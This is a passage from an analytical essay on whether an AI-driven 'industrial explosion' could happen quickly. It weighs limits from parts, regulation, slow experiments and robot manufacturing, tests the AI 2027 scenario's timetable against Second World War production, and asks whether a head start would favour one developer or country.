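So construction times as long as today's would slow an automated economy much less than one might expect. But these figures assume an economy that already has the right mix of industries, with far more machinery and metal production than the US has now. They also assume that delays are spread evenly, whereas a real fab stops if it lacks one essential machine, however much steel and concrete the economy produces.

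*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) projects that electricity generation would double about four years after full automation, the point at which AI can do every job, and double again two years later. This growth would be of little help to a developer that needed power the year after full automation.

Even a robot economy that doubled every year would grow more slowly than AI compute, which now doubles about every nine months. An industrial explosion would let compute keep growing after AI had taken all the wafers, turbines and electricians it could from other customers, but compute growth would exceed today's pace only after the robot economy's doubling time had fallen a good deal.

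### Scarce parts, slow tests and clumsy robots

Critics of the idea point to raw materials, regulation, the slowness of physical experiments and the limits of today's robots.

The raw-materials objection seems to be the weakest of these. Mining makes up about 1 percent of US output, so even a large rise in its costs would have little effect on overall growth. Binder estimates that mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc might need two to three times as much equipment per ton over the first several doublings. Together with similar increases for iron and other ores, this would lower the yearly growth rate by about 0.02.

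Oil is the exception. Building enough factories and equipment to quadruple the economy would use up most of the remaining oil. Switching to solar, batteries and nuclear power would make the doubling time closer to two years than one.

Specialized parts are a more immediate problem than ore. Denain and Rivière (2026) found in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that a humanoid robot needs 20 to 40 reducers, precise gears that trade a motor's speed for force. If robot makers bought the entire world supply of the scarcest kinds, they could build about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière think reducer output could rise 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand suddenly jumped, because making reducers requires far less precision than a chip fab does. The earlier stages of an industrial explosion would still depend on EUV lithography machines, which do require chip-fab precision.

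On regulation, Binder replies that the profits would be so large that at least one government would allow the robots. If one state banned them, the factories would move to a neighboring one. xAI did something similar on a small scale when it put the power plant for Colossus 2 across the state line from Memphis. Binder also argued, in a conversation with Forethought, that competition makes restraint unstable. But he is asking whether the explosion would ever happen, and for that question he calls a few years' delay "a rounding error". A delay that long could decide a race between developers that are seven months apart.

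Binder gives a similar answer to those who say some jobs will always need people. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to that task, and production could grow 20-fold before labor ran short. This works if the freed workers can learn the job quickly enough. Training a truck driver to polish mirrors for lithography machines, for example, might take longer than the growth it is meant to support.

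Slow experiments matter more to Hadshar and Davidson's later stages than to Binder's estimate, which assumes no new technology. If a chipmaker has to see the results of one batch of wafers before starting the next, and each batch takes 100 days, it gets fewer than four rounds of tests a year. AI could choose better tests, simulate some of them and run many wafers in parallel. But an AI that learned ten times as much from each test as people do would get a one-time gain. It would need a tenth as many tests to reach a given level of skill, but each further round would still take 100 days.

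Robots are still far from ready. According to Denain and Rivière, the world made only about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and buyers wanted most of them for research or publicity. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) points out that training a robot takes recordings of touch, movement and contact with real objects, which are slow and expensive to collect. Language models, by contrast, could learn from text already on the internet. Binder counters that the hardware is good enough, because people have used remote-controlled arms for delicate work since the 1940s. On this view, the missing part is a machine that can control the arms as well as a person does.

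That may be right about skill, but the robots still have to be manufactured. Denain and Rivière consider a scenario in which demand for humanoid robots jumps at the end of 2027 and companies spend much of 2028 building factories. Building a factory takes 6 to 9 months in China and two years or more in most Western countries, though converting a car plant takes only 6 to 10 months. They think that by the end of 2030, production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million is plausible. They assume that ordinary people run the factories and that robots do little of the building.

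### The timetable in AI 2027

AI 2027, a 2025 scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is much faster. In the version where the US and China keep racing, AI far surpasses humans by the end of 2027. During 2028 both countries create special economic zones where AI plans production and their governments waive most rules. AI uses phones and smart glasses to tell human workers how to convert old factories. By the end of the year the zones are making a million robots a month. This new economy would double in about a year on its own, and trade with the rest of the economy makes it grow faster.

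The one-year figure rests partly on a comparison with car factories, which make roughly their own weight in cars in less than a year. But a car factory can't build another car factory, so the comparison mostly shows that a year isn't absurd.

The scenario's million robots a month is 12 million a year, which is above the range Denain and Rivière find plausible after three years of effort. The scenario reaches that rate in about one year. The comparison is rough because the scenario's robots aren't all humanoids. The scenario also has superintelligent managers, but they would still need reducers and finished factories in 2028, and most of the suppliers' lead times would have begun before the managers existed.

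Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* separates limits on AI progress, such as compute, from limits on automation, such as factory construction and regulation. If both held, AI would transform the world gradually over decades. The AI 2027 scenario assumes that better software overcomes the limits on AI progress, so a superintelligence is already in charge by the time factories have to be built.

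In 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a plan that it recommends rather than predicts. *AI 2040* says superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without decisive action by the US and Chinese governments, about three years later than in the first scenario. The group still expects an industrial explosion. According to a footnote that one reader quotes, the world economy would grow about 200-fold during the 2030s, doubling roughly every 16 months, even with agreed limits on AI and robots.

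### What happened in the Second World War

Wartime production is the usual evidence that industry can grow this fast, and AI 2027 uses it as a model. The figures for US military aircraft are impressive:

| Year | Aircraft built (approximate) | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 2,100 | — |
| 1940 | 6,000 | 2.9 times |
| 1941 | 19,000 | 3.2 times |
| 1942 | 48,000 | 2.5 times |
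| 1943 | 86,000 | 1.8 times |
| 1944 | 96,000 | 1.1 times |

Aircraft output rose about 45-fold in five years without robots, doubling every 11 months on average. The planes also got bigger, so their total weight grew even faster.

But total US economic output rose by only about 90 percent over those five years. Aircraft production could grow so quickly because it began as a tiny industry and took workers, metal and factories from other industries. The US also had millions of unemployed people in 1939, and in early 1942 the government stopped civilian car production. AI compute is growing in much the same way today. An industrial explosion requires doubling the whole industrial base, which is far harder, and the war provides no example of that.

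Preparing for wartime production took years. Britain and France were already paying for larger US aircraft factories through their orders before President Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes a year in May 1940. Ford began building its huge Willow Run bomber plant in Michigan in the spring of 1941. The plant finished its first complete bomber in the fall of 1942 and didn't reach a rate of about one an hour until 1944. Building a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing took even longer, four years with enormous government funding, according to Denain and Rivière.

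The Liberty ships, a class of simple cargo ships, show how much faster assembly can get once the factories exist. The first, the *Patrick Henry*, took 244 days from keel-laying to delivery in December 1941. By 1943 a typical ship took about six weeks. Shipyards built one standard design, welded the hulls instead of riveting them, and made large sections elsewhere in the yard before joining them on the slipway. This let them divide the work into simple jobs that new workers could learn quickly.

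One yard launched the *Robert E. Peary* less than five days after laying its keel, but that was a publicity stunt, and most of the sections were ready in advance. xAI's 122 days in Memphis also leave out much of the work, which was done beforehand. Fast construction also left many Liberty ships with cracked hulls, and a few broke in two.

The ships' engines are an even closer parallel to AI data centers. Factories that made modern steam turbines were busy with navy orders, so the Liberty ships used an old-fashioned piston engine that many more companies could build. Data center developers now buy piston engines when they can't get a large gas turbine.

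On balance, the war supports Hadshar and Davidson's first stage better than the second. It shows that human workers with good management, standard designs and unlimited demand can multiply a chosen industry's output within a few years. AI could probably do the planning better, but the wartime conversion depended on factories that could switch to similar products, such as car plants that switched to making bombers. Hardly any existing factory could switch to making EUV machines.

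Denain and Rivière found much smaller effects in more recent surges, when most companies didn't have a government redirecting the whole economy to help them. US and European production of artillery shells had been flat, and grew 1.7-fold a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

### Would one rival gain, or everyone?

AI that speeds up paperwork may not help any rival if they all have it. Suppose a turbine maker ships 20 GW a year, takes 20 GW of new orders a year, and all its customers finish their permits before ordering. If AI cuts permitting time for all of them from 12 months to one, about 18 GW of orders arrive 11 months early. The wait for a turbine therefore grows by 11 months, and nobody gets power sooner until the maker expands.

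If only one developer had the AI, that developer would join the queue 11 months earlier and get its turbines 11 months earlier. But so far, software companies have sold these tools to any grid operator that wants them, and a faster grid study helps every project in the group. A developer that kept its best AI for its own projects could keep the advantage longer, but it would give up the money from selling access to builders and manufacturers.

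Suppliers would also spread the gains among rivals, as Hanson argued against Yudkowsky, unless one of them owned the new factories or had bought their output years in advance.

Countries could diverge more than companies, because a state can waive rules and keep the new factories within its borders. Binder calculates that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. By the same arithmetic, a seven-month head start means 1.5 times. The share each side reinvests also matters. If two equal economies could grow at a rate of 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would be about twice as large after two years.

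The country that leads in AI might not lead in industry. Forethought discusses whether authoritarian states could build human-level AI later than their rivals and still lead in industry. China can already build a robot factory in well under a year, and its robot makers work close to their parts suppliers. If China got equally capable AI a year after the US but built factories twice as fast, the US might not keep its AI lead long enough to turn it into a lead in factories. But China would have to overcome its shortage of chips to run that AI.
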